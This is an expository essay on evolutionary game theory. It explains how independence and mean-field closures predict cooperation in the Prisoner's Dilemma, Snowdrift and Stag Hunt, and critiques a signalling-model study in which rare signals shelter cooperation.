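# When mean-field models of cooperation fail: independence and correlation in evolutionary games

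## Three social dilemmas and the assumption of independent partners

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what others are doing. John Maynard Smith brought game theory into biology from economics, where it had described rational people choosing their best move. In the evolutionary version, individuals don't need to reason. They inherit a strategy, play it, and leave more or fewer offspring depending on its payoff. Much the same mathematics applies to culture, where people copy those who are doing well.

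Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, define cooperation as behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises that of others. Natural selection would seem to eliminate such behaviour, so its persistence has long been a puzzle in the field. Animals and people cooperate a great deal, and cooperators survive in many computer simulations where the simplest equations predict that they die out. Much of this mismatch comes from the equations' assumption that the partners an individual meets don't depend on its strategy.

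### Four payoffs and three games

Two players meet once, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators each earn R, the reward, and two defectors each earn P, the punishment. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. The ranking of these four payoffs determines the kind of conflict the players face.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for incriminating the other. Incriminating the other counts as defecting, and it is the better move whatever the other suspect does. So both defect, and both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

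The Snowdrift game, which biologists also call Hawk–Dove, swaps the last two payoffs, so T > R > S > P. A snowdrift blocks a road with one driver stuck on each side. Each would prefer to sit in the car while the other shovels. But if the other won't shovel, shovelling alone is better than not getting home.

The Stag Hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, has R > T ≥ P > S. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and either can leave to catch a hare. Neither is tempted to cheat a loyal partner, since half a stag beats a hare, but each risks the other leaving first.

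*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) applies the same signalling mechanism to all three games, and its payoffs are convenient examples. In the order (R, S, T, P), they are (3, 0, 5, 1) for the Prisoner's Dilemma, (3, 1, 5, 0) for Snowdrift and (5, 0, 3, 1) for the Stag Hunt.

### The replicator equation

To get from payoffs to evolution one needs a rule for growth. The standard one is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978: each strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its own average payoff minus the average payoff of the whole population. Let x be the share of cooperators, and let π_C and π_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The population average is xπ_C + (1 − x)π_D, so a cooperator's advantage over that average is (1 − x)(π_C − π_D),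 and the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D).

The factor x(1 − x) is positive as long as both types exist, so the direction of evolution depends only on the sign of the payoff gap, π_C − π_D.

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind this equation: the population is infinite, individuals meet at random (or everyone plays everyone), there are no mutations, and growth is proportional to payoff differences. Random meeting matters most here. A population is well-mixed when every individual is equally likely to meet every other. Physicists call the resulting description mean-field because each individual in effect plays against the population average.

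Averages are a sensible starting point because, as Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, random fluctuations in individual behaviour usually average out in large populations. But a larger population does not make siblings any less alike, so if siblings tend to play with each other, the mean-field error is as large among a billion individuals as among a thousand.

### The payoff gap

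If partners are independent, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, and so does a defector. Their average payoffs are then

π_C = Rx + S(1 − x)

π_D = Tx + P(1 − x),

and the gap is

π_C − π_D = (R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x).

R − T is what a player gains or loses by cooperating with a cooperator, and S − P is what it gains or loses by cooperating with a defector. The gap is the average of these two numbers, weighted by how common each kind of partner is.

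| Game | R − T | S − P | Payoff gap | Outcome with independent partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) | −2 | −1 | −1 − x | Cooperators die out |
| Snowdrift (3, 1, 5, 0) | −2 | +1 | 1 − 3x | Stable mixture, one third cooperators |
| Stag Hunt (5, 0, 3, 1) | +2 | −1 | 3x − 1 | Everyone cooperates if x starts above one third, nobody if below |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma both numbers are negative, so any weighted average of them is negative too. The loss grows as cooperators become common, because there are more of them to exploit. In the demonstration that accompanies Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*, cooperators start at 99% of the population and still go extinct, and the average payoff falls towards P.

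In the snowdrift game, cooperating earns more than defecting against a defector, but less against a cooperator. Cooperators therefore do better when they are rare and worse when they are common, so their share of the population moves towards one third from either side. Cooperation persists at that point, but so does the dilemma, because both types earn 5/3, well below the 3 that everyone would earn if all cooperated.

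In the Stag Hunt the signs are reversed. The gap is again zero when one third of the population cooperates, but this equilibrium is unstable. If 40% cooperate at the start, the gap is +0.2, so cooperators increase, which widens the gap further. If 30% cooperate, the gap is −0.1 and cooperators die out. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt in Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, a shared stag gives a payoff of 4 and a hare gives 3 whatever the partner does, so the threshold is three quarters. Cooperation can therefore persist in the Stag Hunt when partners are independent, but independence doesn't explain how a population of hare hunters would reach the threshold.

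The formula for the balance point, (S − P)/(T + S − R − P), gives one third for Snowdrift and for the Stag Hunt. For the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives −1, which is impossible for a share of cooperators. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, sorts all games with two strategies this way into four regimes: defection wins, the two strategies coexist, the starting point decides, or cooperation wins. Of the three dilemmas, the arithmetic supports the conclusion that evolution favours defection only for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but writers sometimes extend it to social dilemmas in general. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner’s dilemma to a harmony game* (2026), for example, introduces well-mixed social dilemmas as cases where evolutionary stability favours selfish behaviour.

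### Two ways out of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Cooperation also dies out when the Prisoner's Dilemma is played in groups larger than two. Bergstrom proves this for groups of any size that form, reproduce according to the payoffs of their founding members, and then dissolve into the general population before new groups form. If cooperators and defectors are equally likely to join any given mix of groupmates, defectors have more expected descendants in every round, because in each mix a defector does better than a cooperator would in its place. Cooperation can therefore survive in such a model only if the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma or if cooperators and defectors face different distributions of groupmates.

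It can be hard to tell these two escapes apart. In Maynard Smith's 1964 model, two randomly chosen mice settle in each haystack and breed there all summer, until the harvest drives all the mice back into the meadow. In a mixed haystack, the aggressive mouse's descendants wipe out the timid one's. A haystack with two timid founders produces 1 + K times as many mice as one with two aggressive founders. If K is greater than 1, timid mice take over once their share passes 1/K. Counted by their descendants at harvest, the founders are playing a Stag Hunt, so the proof that rules out altruism among randomly chosen partners does not apply, even though the timid mice look like altruists.

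Bergstrom also gives a different reading of a related model with long-lived groups. Just before such a group breaks up, its members are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they tend to be of the same type because they share ancestors. A modeller can therefore describe the same animals as independent players of a game more favourable to cooperation or as correlated players of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so whether partners are independent depends partly on the chosen time scale.

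### When like meets like

The effect of correlation is easiest to see in the donation game, a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator gives up c to provide its partner with a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector gives nothing. So R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. With independent partners, both types receive the same average benefit but only cooperators give up c, so the payoff gap is −c for every value of x.

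Now let p_C be the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, and p_D the chance that a defector's partner is one. A cooperator earns bp_C − c on average and a defector earns bp_D. The gap is b(p_C − p_D) − c, so cooperators increase exactly when

b(p_C − p_D) > c.

The assortment a is the difference p_C − p_D. It is zero when partners are independent and 1 when each type meets only its own kind. If a gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, cooperation needs an assortment above one third. This is demanding for a few cooperators in a large population of defectors, because they have to meet one another more than a third of the time despite making up almost none of the population.

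The condition has the same form as a famous result in biology. W. D. Hamilton argued in 1964 that costly help to relatives can spread if rb > c, where r is their relatedness. Biologists often define r by ancestry. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (2021), for example, defines it as the probability that a gene copy from the helper is identical by descent to the copy at the same place in the recipient. In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (2002), Skyrms derives the rule without mentioning ancestry. He takes the ordinary formula for expected payoff, replaces the plain chance of meeting a cooperator with the chance given one's own strategy, and obtains b(p_C − p_D) > c, where p_C − p_D takes the place of r.

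The two definitions agree for full siblings. Suppose each child copies the behaviour of one parent, chosen at random, and that parents do not pair up by type. Two full siblings copy the same parent half the time and otherwise copy two unrelated people. A cooperator's sibling then cooperates with probability 1/2 + x/2 and a defector's sibling with probability x/2, so the difference is 1/2 at every x, equal to the relatedness of full siblings. Bergstrom calls this difference the index of assortativity and calculates it for several other family arrangements, including some with cultural inheritance, in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*.

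Partners can resemble each other for reasons other than ancestry. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, show that the same difference equals the covariance between the two partners' strategies divided by the variance of strategies in the population, a purely statistical quantity. In a 1975 passage that Skyrms quotes, Hamilton also treated kinship as just one way for altruists to meet each other, and counted mutual recognition as another that would work equally well.

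The two meeting probabilities are linked because every time a cooperator meets a defector, a defector meets a cooperator, so x(1 − p_C) must equal (1 − x)p_D. Together with the definition of a, this gives p_C = a + (1 − a)x and p_D = (1 − a)x. When a is positive, we can think of a fraction a of encounters as always being with one's own type and the rest as random.

These expressions also work for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1), where the payoff gap becomes (3a − 1) − (1 − a)x. With a = 0 it is −1 − x, as before. With a = 0.4 it is 0.2(1 − 3x), one fifth of the Snowdrift gap. A population playing this Prisoner's Dilemma with an assortment of 0.4 would therefore follow the same path as a well-mixed Snowdrift population, but five times more slowly, and would also settle at one third cooperators. From a = 0.5 upwards, cooperators take over. Unlike in the donation game, where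 the same threshold for a applies at every x, the value of a that cooperators need rises as they spread, because the payoffs are not the sum of a separate cost and benefit. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) examines this complication.

Correlation can also hurt cooperators. In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) consider groups whose members pay into a common pot that everyone shares. In randomly formed groups, cooperators and defectors have on average the same number of cooperating companions. If instead every group contains exactly one cooperator, every defector has one cooperating companion and cooperators have none. Cooperators then do worse than defectors even when their own share of the pot more than repays what they put in.

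### Independence inside the individual

The correlations discussed so far are between partners. The traits that a single individual carries can also be correlated, even when partners meet entirely at random.

Suppose everyone in a large population playing the donation game inherits a red or a blue badge, and 10% wear red. Ten per cent carry an inherited rule to help anyone in red, and everyone else helps nobody. Pairs form at random. If badge and rule are unlinked, carriers of the rule wear red no more often than other people. Carriers and non-carriers therefore both receive help in 1% of meetings, when they wear red and their partner carries the rule. But carriers also lose c by helping in the 10% of meetings where their partner wears red. Their average payoff is 0.1c lower, so the rule disappears.

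Now suppose that the red-badge wearers and the carriers of the rule are the same people. A carrier receives help in 10% of its meetings and gives help in 10%, for an average payoff of 0.1(b − c). Everyone else earns nothing, so the rule spreads. Nobody has changed whom they meet, but the badge and the rule now occur in the same individuals, and this linkage directs the rule's benefits to its carriers.

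Fletcher and Doebeli's condition covers both cases because it depends on how much help carriers of a cooperative gene receive from others, not on whether their partners are related to them. In 1964, Hamilton imagined an extreme form of linkage in which a single gene produces a visible mark, the ability to recognise it, and kindness towards those who bear it. Biologists now call such genes greenbeards, and according to *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), the most general form of Hamilton's rule also applies to them.

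The linkage between badge and helping is fragile when they are separate traits. A mutant that wears the red badge but helps nobody gains 0.1b per meeting on average and gives up nothing, so it does better than the helpers. As its descendants multiply, the badge becomes a worse guide to who will help. Whether cooperation lasts depends on how quickly free-riders arise and how quickly new badges replace old ones, and average frequencies alone give no information about either rate.

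### Closures, and what a simulation can test

When correlations matter, the replicator equation for the donation game is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(ba − c), where the assortment a is unknown because it depends on how often cooperators pair with cooperators. The modeller can write an equation for how those pairs change over time, but the change in a pair depends on who else its members interact with, so the equation involves groups of three. The equation for groups of three in turn involves groups of four. At some point the modeller has to stop and express the unknown quantity in terms of those already in the equations, a step called a closure.

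The independence closure sets every such correlation to zero, which gives the outcomes in the table above. Pair approximation, another closure, tracks the frequencies of pairs and estimates those of larger groups from them.

The need for a closure is even greater with signals. In the simulations by Abolhasani and colleagues, there are 100 signals, and each individual carries a list that determines whether it cooperates or defects in response to each one. That makes 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, about 10³⁰, in a population of at most 1,800. For each signal, their independence closure tracks only how common the signal is and what share of the population cooperates on seeing it. It does not track which signals and lists occur together in the same individual.

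They add that if the closure reproduces a qualitative result from a simulation, that result does not depend on the correlations the closure leaves out. If the closure does not reproduce the result, those correlations are part of the explanation.

The first half of this holds up well, but the second needs some care, because a simulation usually differs from the replicator equation in having a finite population and mutation as well as correlations. If cooperators persist in a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutation may be replacing the ones that selection removes. A fair test is to add mutation and random noise to the closure and then check whether it still differs from the simulation. Abolhasani and colleagues include both.

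Even then, a failed closure does not show which correlation was missing, and a repaired closure may match the simulation for the wrong reason. For example, a well-mixed Snowdrift game and a Prisoner's Dilemma with an assortment of 0.4 can both settle at the one-third mixture, so the final share of cooperators does not distinguish them.

One can instead measure the correlation inside the simulation, as *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (2017) does for a model in which individuals sort themselves into groups. With the assortment r computed from the simulated groups, cooperators increased when rb > c, as predicted. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the condition is close to an accounting identity once r has been measured in the same groups. Predicting r from how individuals move, inherit and reproduce is much harder, and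 Fletcher and Doebeli consider finding the mechanisms that produce assortment to be the real problem of altruism.

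## A signalling model in which independence explains two dilemmas out of three

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour simulated one signalling mechanism in all three dilemmas, then solved an independence closure of it that included mutation and noise. The closure predicts the right kind of outcome in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation survives in the simulation but not in the closure.

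### What an agent inherits

Each agent inherits a list of responses, which holds "cooperate" or "defect" for each of the 100 signals, and a set of probabilities for emitting those signals. When two agents meet, each emits a signal according to its probabilities and then takes the action its list gives for the other's signal. In an earlier version of the model, from *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* (Salahshour, 2019), an agent's action also depended on its own signal.

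The signals have no built-in meaning. Emitting signal 37 elicits cooperation only if many agents happen to have "cooperate" in the 37th place on their lists. Each signal lowers its emitter's payoff by a fixed amount, which varies between signals but is at most 0.5, a quarter of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Encounters are one-shot, so agents cannot reciprocate or build reputations.

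An agent with payoff π then has fitness e^(βπ), where β sets the strength of selection. The exponential keeps the expected number of offspring positive even when the payoff is negative, as it is for a cooperator who meets a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earns 0 minus the cost of its signal. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that negative payoffs limit the strength of selection when fitness is linear in payoff, and that exponential fitness removes this limit. Abolhasani and colleagues set β to 1, which makes selection so strong that an agent that earns 5 expects about 148 times as many offspring as one that earns 0.

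All 1,800 agents reproduce and die at once, and each newcomer copies a parent chosen with probability proportional to fitness. This is a Wright–Fisher process. The main runs last 100,000 generations.

Two kinds of copying error can occur at each birth, each with probability one in a thousand. A signal mutation shifts about a sixth of the offspring's total signalling probability onto one randomly chosen signal. A strategy mutation resets ten of the hundred responses, each to a random value. Any particular response is therefore reset about once in 10,000 births, and half of the resets produce "cooperate" however badly cooperators are doing.

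### Partial cooperation without neighbours

In the well-mixed runs, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift both settled into partial cooperation, and the Stag Hunt reached near-complete cooperation. In the first two games, the most common encounter was between a cooperator and a defector. Abolhasani and colleagues plot these shares over time and describe them in words but don't give averages, so readers can compare the levels of partial cooperation in the two games only by eye.

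Mixed encounters, in which one player cooperates and the other defects, can be the most common kind even if signals do not divide the roles between the players. If each agent cooperated with probability x, regardless of what its partner did, a share 2x(1 − x) of encounters would be mixed. That is more than the share of mutual cooperation or of mutual defection whenever x lies between one third and two thirds. Only a share above 2x(1 − x) would suggest coordination.

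Mixed encounters also affect welfare differently in the two games. In this Snowdrift game, a cooperator and a defector earn 1 and 5, the same total as two cooperators, so only mutual defection lowers the total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they earn 0 and 5, one less than two cooperators earn together.

A signal's success depended less on how much sending it reduced an agent's payoff than on how much cooperation it attracted. Signals that reduced the payoff only slightly were often common, but a signal lasted only while others kept cooperating in response to it. Once it had spread, agents who defected on seeing it did better, and it became less common.

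Signalling doesn't sustain cooperation in every well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, study a donation game in which players can announce an intention to cooperate before they act. Unconditional cooperators announce and cooperate, conditional cooperators announce and cooperate only with others who announce, fakers announce and defect, and silent defectors do neither. Announcing deducts nothing from a player's payoff, but thinking may deduct a small amount from the payoffs of conditional cooperators and fakers. As selection strengthens, fakers take over if there is no deduction for thinking, and silent defectors take over if the deduction is 0.1. All four strategies have about equal shares of the population only when selection is so weak that payoffs have little effect.

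Weak selection can't explain the cooperation that Abolhasani and colleagues found. *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* (2014) gives the product of selection strength and population size as a rough guide. The game dominates when the product is far above 1, and chance dominates when it is far below 1. Here it is 1,800. A likelier reason for the difference is that Song and colleagues' model has only one signal for announcing cooperation. Once fakers use it, cooperators have no other signal to move to, whereas those in the 2026 model have 99 others. The models also differ in their mutation rates, since Song and colleagues assume that each mutant strategy takes over or disappears before the next one arises.

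### Neighbours on a lattice

Abolhasani and colleagues then placed 1,600 agents on a 40 by 40 lattice, where they interact locally, and ran the model for 10,000 generations. Cooperation rose in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, but in the Stag Hunt it was already close to its maximum. Across most of the other parameter values they tried, cooperation was higher on the lattice than in the well-mixed population. The paper again shows these results only as curves and heat maps, without giving numbers.

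The lattice also changes which signals survive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, signals last longer and occupy local patches, because a signal can spread with a successful local family even when it isn't the best one in the population. In the Stag Hunt, the population quickly settles on a narrow band of low-cost signals.

It is harder to judge how much of the extra cooperation comes from the signals. Neighbours on a lattice tend to share ancestors and therefore strategies, which can help cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma even without signals. The rise in Snowdrift is more striking, because lattices without signals often lower cooperation in that game.

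Song and colleagues' model provides something close to a control for the effect of the lattice alone. Their lattice has 200 by 200 players, with a sucker's payoff of −0.2 and a temptation of 1.2 on a scale where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. When the cost of thinking is high, conditional cooperators and fakers die out and silent defectors dominate, so at those payoffs the lattice alone doesn't save the unconditional cooperators. At intermediate costs, between about 0.14 and 0.26, conditional cooperators survive and unconditional ones persist alongside them. At least in that model, unconditional cooperators need both signalling and local interaction to persist.

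### When the game itself varies

In another set of runs, each pair plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with probability q and otherwise a second game, which is Snowdrift in one series and the Stag Hunt in the other. An agent's response still depends only on the signal it sees, so it can't cooperate in one game and defect in the other.

The baseline without signals comes from *Cooperation in two-dimensional mixed-games* (Amaral, Wardil and da Silva, 2015). It proves that a random mixture of two games evolves like the single game with the average payoffs if players' strategies are independent of which game they draw and the rates at which strategies change are linear in payoff. Exponential fitness violates the second condition, but with these payoffs the most important part of the prediction doesn't depend on the theorem.

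The Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) and Snowdrift (3, 1, 5, 0) differ only in that S and P are swapped. If each game is equally likely (q = 0.5), cooperating and defecting against a defector give the same expected fitness, whatever the fitness function, and defecting against a cooperator still gives more. So without signals or neighbours, cooperators should die out once q reaches 0.5. With average payoffs, the stable share of cooperators is (1 − 2q)/(3 − 2q), which falls from one third at q = 0 to one fifth at q = 0.25 and zero at q = 0.5.

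In the simulated well-mixed population, by contrast, cooperation in the mixture of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift stayed nearly level as q increased. This also makes up for some of the missing numbers, because it means that the pure Prisoner's Dilemma supports about as much cooperation as pure Snowdrift.

For the mixture with the Stag Hunt, in which R and T change places, cooperators should again die out when q is 0.5 or more. Below that, with average payoffs, they need a share above 1/(3 − 4q) to spread. If half of the responses are cooperative at the start, the population should therefore reach full cooperation when q is below a quarter and none when q is above it. In the simulation, however, cooperation was close to complete when Stag Hunts were common and declined gradually as they became rarer.

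On the lattice, cooperation was higher throughout. It declined slightly with q in the Snowdrift mixture, and in the Stag Hunt mixture it persisted further into the range where the Prisoner's Dilemma dominates. Abolhasani and colleagues conclude that the conventions sustaining cooperation in one game carry over to the other. The well-mixed runs are better evidence for this than the lattice runs, because a lattice can make a mixture more cooperative than its average game even without signals. Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations*, found that on networks and lattices the mixture matches the average game only if the two games are similar. On a scale where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, they matched as long as each game's S was within 0.2 of the average. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift payoffs used here are about twice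 as far apart as that.

### The independence closure, step by step

The closure replaces the 1,800 agents with two numbers for each signal i, its frequency ρ_i in the population and the share x_i of the population that cooperates on seeing it. In each generation, the responses change before the signals do.

An agent about to respond to signal i has also emitted some signal j, and whether its partner cooperates depends on j. The closure assumes that j is a random draw from the signals in the population. Let X be the sum of ρ_j x_j over all signals, which is the chance that a randomly chosen agent cooperates with a random partner. The expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting, π_C and π_D, are those of the previous section with X in place of the share of cooperators, so neither depends on i.

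Selection then turns x_i into

x_i e^(βπ_C) / [x_i e^(βπ_C) + (1 − x_i) e^(βπ_D)].

Selection multiplies the odds of cooperation, x_i/(1 − x_i), by e raised to β times the payoff gap, and this factor is the same for every signal.

Mutation moves each x_i a ten-thousandth of the way towards one half. The program then adds a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ_x √(x_i(1 − x_i)/N), where N is 1,800, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

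The signals evolve in the same way. An agent that emits signal i meets cooperation with probability x_i and cooperates itself with probability X. Its payoff is therefore

X x_i R + X(1 − x_i)S + (1 − X)x_i T + (1 − X)(1 − x_i)P − c_i,

where c_i is the cost of the signal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a signal that everybody cooperates with earns 4 − X more than one that nobody cooperates with, before costs. That is at least six times the largest possible cost, so even in the closure the responses to a signal can easily outweigh its price. Selection multiplies each ρ_i by e raised to β times this payoff, rescaled so that the frequencies add up to 1. Mutation then moves them slightly towards equality, and chance adds another error.

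The formula for the noise comes from random sampling in a Wright–Fisher population, for which σ would be 1. Abolhasani and colleagues use 5 for the responses and 10 for the signals, and they also solve the closure with no noise. Sampling would produce noise as large as theirs in populations of 72 and 18 agents, respectively. The two versions span noise levels from zero to well above what 1,800 agents would produce, and in each game they lead to the same conclusion about cooperation.

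### What the closure gives for each game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the payoff gap is −1 − X, which is negative for every possible X. If half of all responses are cooperative at the start, the gap is −1.5, and selection reduces the cooperative share to 18% after one generation, 6% after two and 2% after three. Without noise, the decline stops only where mutation replaces cooperative responses as quickly as selection removes them, at about 0.008%, or about 14 of the population's 180,000 responses. So mutation is far too weak here to explain why cooperators survive in a simulation.

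In the other two games, the closure gives the familiar outcomes for independent partners, with a mixture near one third in Snowdrift and near-complete cooperation above the threshold in the Stag Hunt. Both outcomes agree qualitatively with the simulations.

Noise does matter for the signals. Without it, the closure concentrates the population much more strongly on the cheapest signal than the simulation does. Selection multiplies the odds of cooperation by the same factor for every signal, so it can't make the response to one signal differ from the response to another. Mutation wears away any initial differences over some ten thousand generations, after which all signals receive the same treatment and differ only in cost. Random errors keep recreating differences in treatment, which keeps more signals in use.

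This limits what we can learn about signalling from the closure's two successes. The closure explains the level of cooperation in essentially the same way as the replicator equation, which involves no signals. The agreement suggests that signals aren't needed for cooperation to persist in those two games.

Even that conclusion rests on a loose comparison between words such as "partial" and curves on separate plots. If cooperators made up exactly one third and paired independently, mixed encounters and mutual defection would each account for four ninths of all encounters. In the Snowdrift simulation, mixed encounters are clearly the most common, so either cooperation is above one third or the roles are coordinated to some degree. Either would be a departure from the closure, hidden by its qualitative success.

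Besides independence, the closure makes a second approximation by putting the average payoff into the exponential. This is accurate if agents have many encounters before they reproduce. If each has only one, the right quantity is the average of the exponentials, which gives far more weight to a defector's payoff of 5. In Snowdrift without signals, cooperators would then balance at about 1.3% of the population instead of 33%, because (e⁵ − e³) is some 75 times as large as (e¹ − e⁰). The Stag Hunt threshold would fall to the same 1.3%, which makes full cooperation even easier to reach. So with a single encounter per generation, average frequencies would not explain partial cooperation in Snowdrift either. Running the agents without signals, under the same fitness rule, would show whether average frequencies explain it in the agent model.

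### Why it fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the closure, the payoff gap is the same for every response, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is always negative. Cooperating therefore gives a lower payoff whatever the signal, so all 100 shares x_i fall together.

Part of the error comes from weighting and has nothing to do with correlation. An agent uses its response to signal i only when a partner emits signal i. If 1% of agents emit it, an agent that wrongly cooperates on seeing it suffers the loss in 1% of encounters. The closure applies the full loss to every response in every generation, as if each encounter used all of them. With 100 equally common signals, this makes selection against cooperation a hundred times too strong. Correcting it would raise the balance between mutation and selection from 0.008% to about half a percent, still far from the simulation. The correction matters more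 when signals are unequally common, because selection barely affects responses to the rarest ones. Abolhasani and colleagues also use rare signals in their own repair, which gives agents a bonus for cooperating with partners that emit them.

The more fundamental omission is the link between emitting a signal and cooperating with those who emit it, which determined whether the helping rule spread in the red-badge example. Suppose 1% of agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma population emit signal i and 1% cooperate on seeing it, while every other response is "defect" and all signals cost the same. If emitting and cooperating are independent, the cooperators earn 0.01 less than the rest. If the same agents do both, they earn 3 instead of 1 when they meet each other, which happens in 1% of their encounters, so they earn 0.02 more than the rest and their share grows.

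These two populations are identical under the closure. In both, ρ_i is 0.01, x_i is 0.01 and X is 0.0001, so the closure gives a payoff gap of −1.0001 and predicts that cooperation declines. Changing the noise or mutation rate can't fix this, because the 200 numbers the closure tracks leave out the information that decides the outcome.

Inheritance alone produces links of this kind, since offspring receive their parent's signal probabilities and response list together, but the links fade. Scott, Grafen and West (2022), in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier’s paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, model tags and helping as two genes that reshuffling can separate. In their model, a rare tag becomes statistically associated with helping, which makes both more common, and the association weakens as the tag spreads. In the 2026 simulations, too, cooperation with a signal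 often peaks shortly after the signal appears, before many defectors use it.

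## Why rare signals shelter cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Signals that few agents emit probably shelter the cooperators that the independence closure misses in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2019, Salahshour used the earlier version of the model to describe how this could work.

### The cycle

Suppose hardly anyone emits signal 37. Agents who would cooperate on seeing it almost never see it, so this response barely affects their payoffs and can become common through mutation and luck. Once enough agents have it, those who emit signal 37 earn high payoffs and the signal spreads. Among its emitters, defectors earn more than cooperators and multiply faster, so encounters between a cooperator and a defector become common. By then agents see signal 37 often, and those who cooperate with it earn less and leave fewer offspring. The signal stops attracting cooperation and becomes rare again.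 Meanwhile, cooperative responses to some other rare signal have been becoming more common.

Salahshour calls this a "signaling war" and uses it to explain why signals that lower the sender's payoff survive. Agents send these signals less often, so selection rarely acts on the responses to them. Cooperation with the senders builds up, which makes up for the lost payoff.

The simulations had 400 agents and 20 signals. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0.2), and an agent's expected number of offspring was proportional to its payoff. About half of the responses that agents carried stayed cooperative. Most of the time, encounters between a cooperator and a defector were the most common kind. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection had similar shares. Salahshour concludes that agents somehow coordinate on unequal roles. But agents who each cooperated at random about half the time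 would produce the same pattern, as in the 2026 model.

The high share of cooperative responses is less surprising given how rarely an agent uses each one. Each agent carries 400 responses, one for every combination of its own signal and its partner's. If all signals are equally common, an agent uses any particular response in one encounter out of 400. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2, so one extra cooperative response lowers its expected payoff by 0.0005. This is about one part in 800 of the average payoff, which is about 0.4 before signal costs. Multiplying this relative disadvantage by the population size gives 0.5, so by the rough guide from the previous section, chance is about as strong as selection even for an average signal, and stronger for a rare one.

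### Frequency follows payoff more than price

Salahshour tested this account in five games by ranking the 20 signals by average frequency and comparing that ranking with their rankings by average payoff from emitting them and by price. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Game | Frequency and payoff | Frequency and price |
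|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.93 | −0.46 |
| Turn-taking dilemma | 0.97 | −0.13 |
| Snowdrift | 0.92 | −0.37 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.96 | −0.52 |
| Leader | 0.96 | −0.59 |

The turn-taking dilemma is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the temptation to defect is so high that a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. In Battle of the Sexes and Leader, two players also earn the most in total by choosing different actions. The link with payoff was statistically significant in all five games. The link with price was weaker in every game, and it was not statistically significant in Snowdrift or the turn-taking dilemma.

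The strong correlations with payoff arise partly because agents reproduce in proportion to payoff and pass on their signals. The weak correlations with price are more informative because the highest price was a quarter of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, so price could have determined the ranking if agents had treated all signals similarly.

Salahshour also tested whether changes in signals came before or after changes in responses, by measuring how well the past of one predicted the future of the other in runs of 50,000 steps. When responses mutated more slowly than signals, signal frequencies followed the cooperation available to them. When signals mutated more slowly, defection against each signal followed that signal's frequency. The cycle needs influence in both directions, and these runs show both, though at different mutation rates.

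### Neglect and shared ancestry

The cycle does not require the agents that emit a signal to be the ones that cooperate with it. Cooperation with signal 37 builds up because agents rarely use their response to that signal, and this would happen even if every agent's responses were unrelated to its signals.

Shared ancestry can also shelter cooperators, and this does require linkage. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) starts with a population that always defects and introduces mutants with a secret handshake, a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. The mutants cooperate with others who give the signal and defect against everyone else. They take over because they cooperate among themselves and, against defectors, lose only the payoff given up to signal. Other mutants then imitate the handshake and defect against everybody,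 until a group with a new handshake arises. As the chance of mutation goes to zero, the population cooperates half the time on average.

Here a single mutant acquires both the signal and the response to it, and its descendants inherit both. Imitators, which copy the signal without the response, then break the link between the two. The link is looser in the 2026 model, because separate mutations change an agent's signals and its responses. But offspring inherit both from the same parent, so a family that has started to emit a signal may also cooperate with others that emit it.

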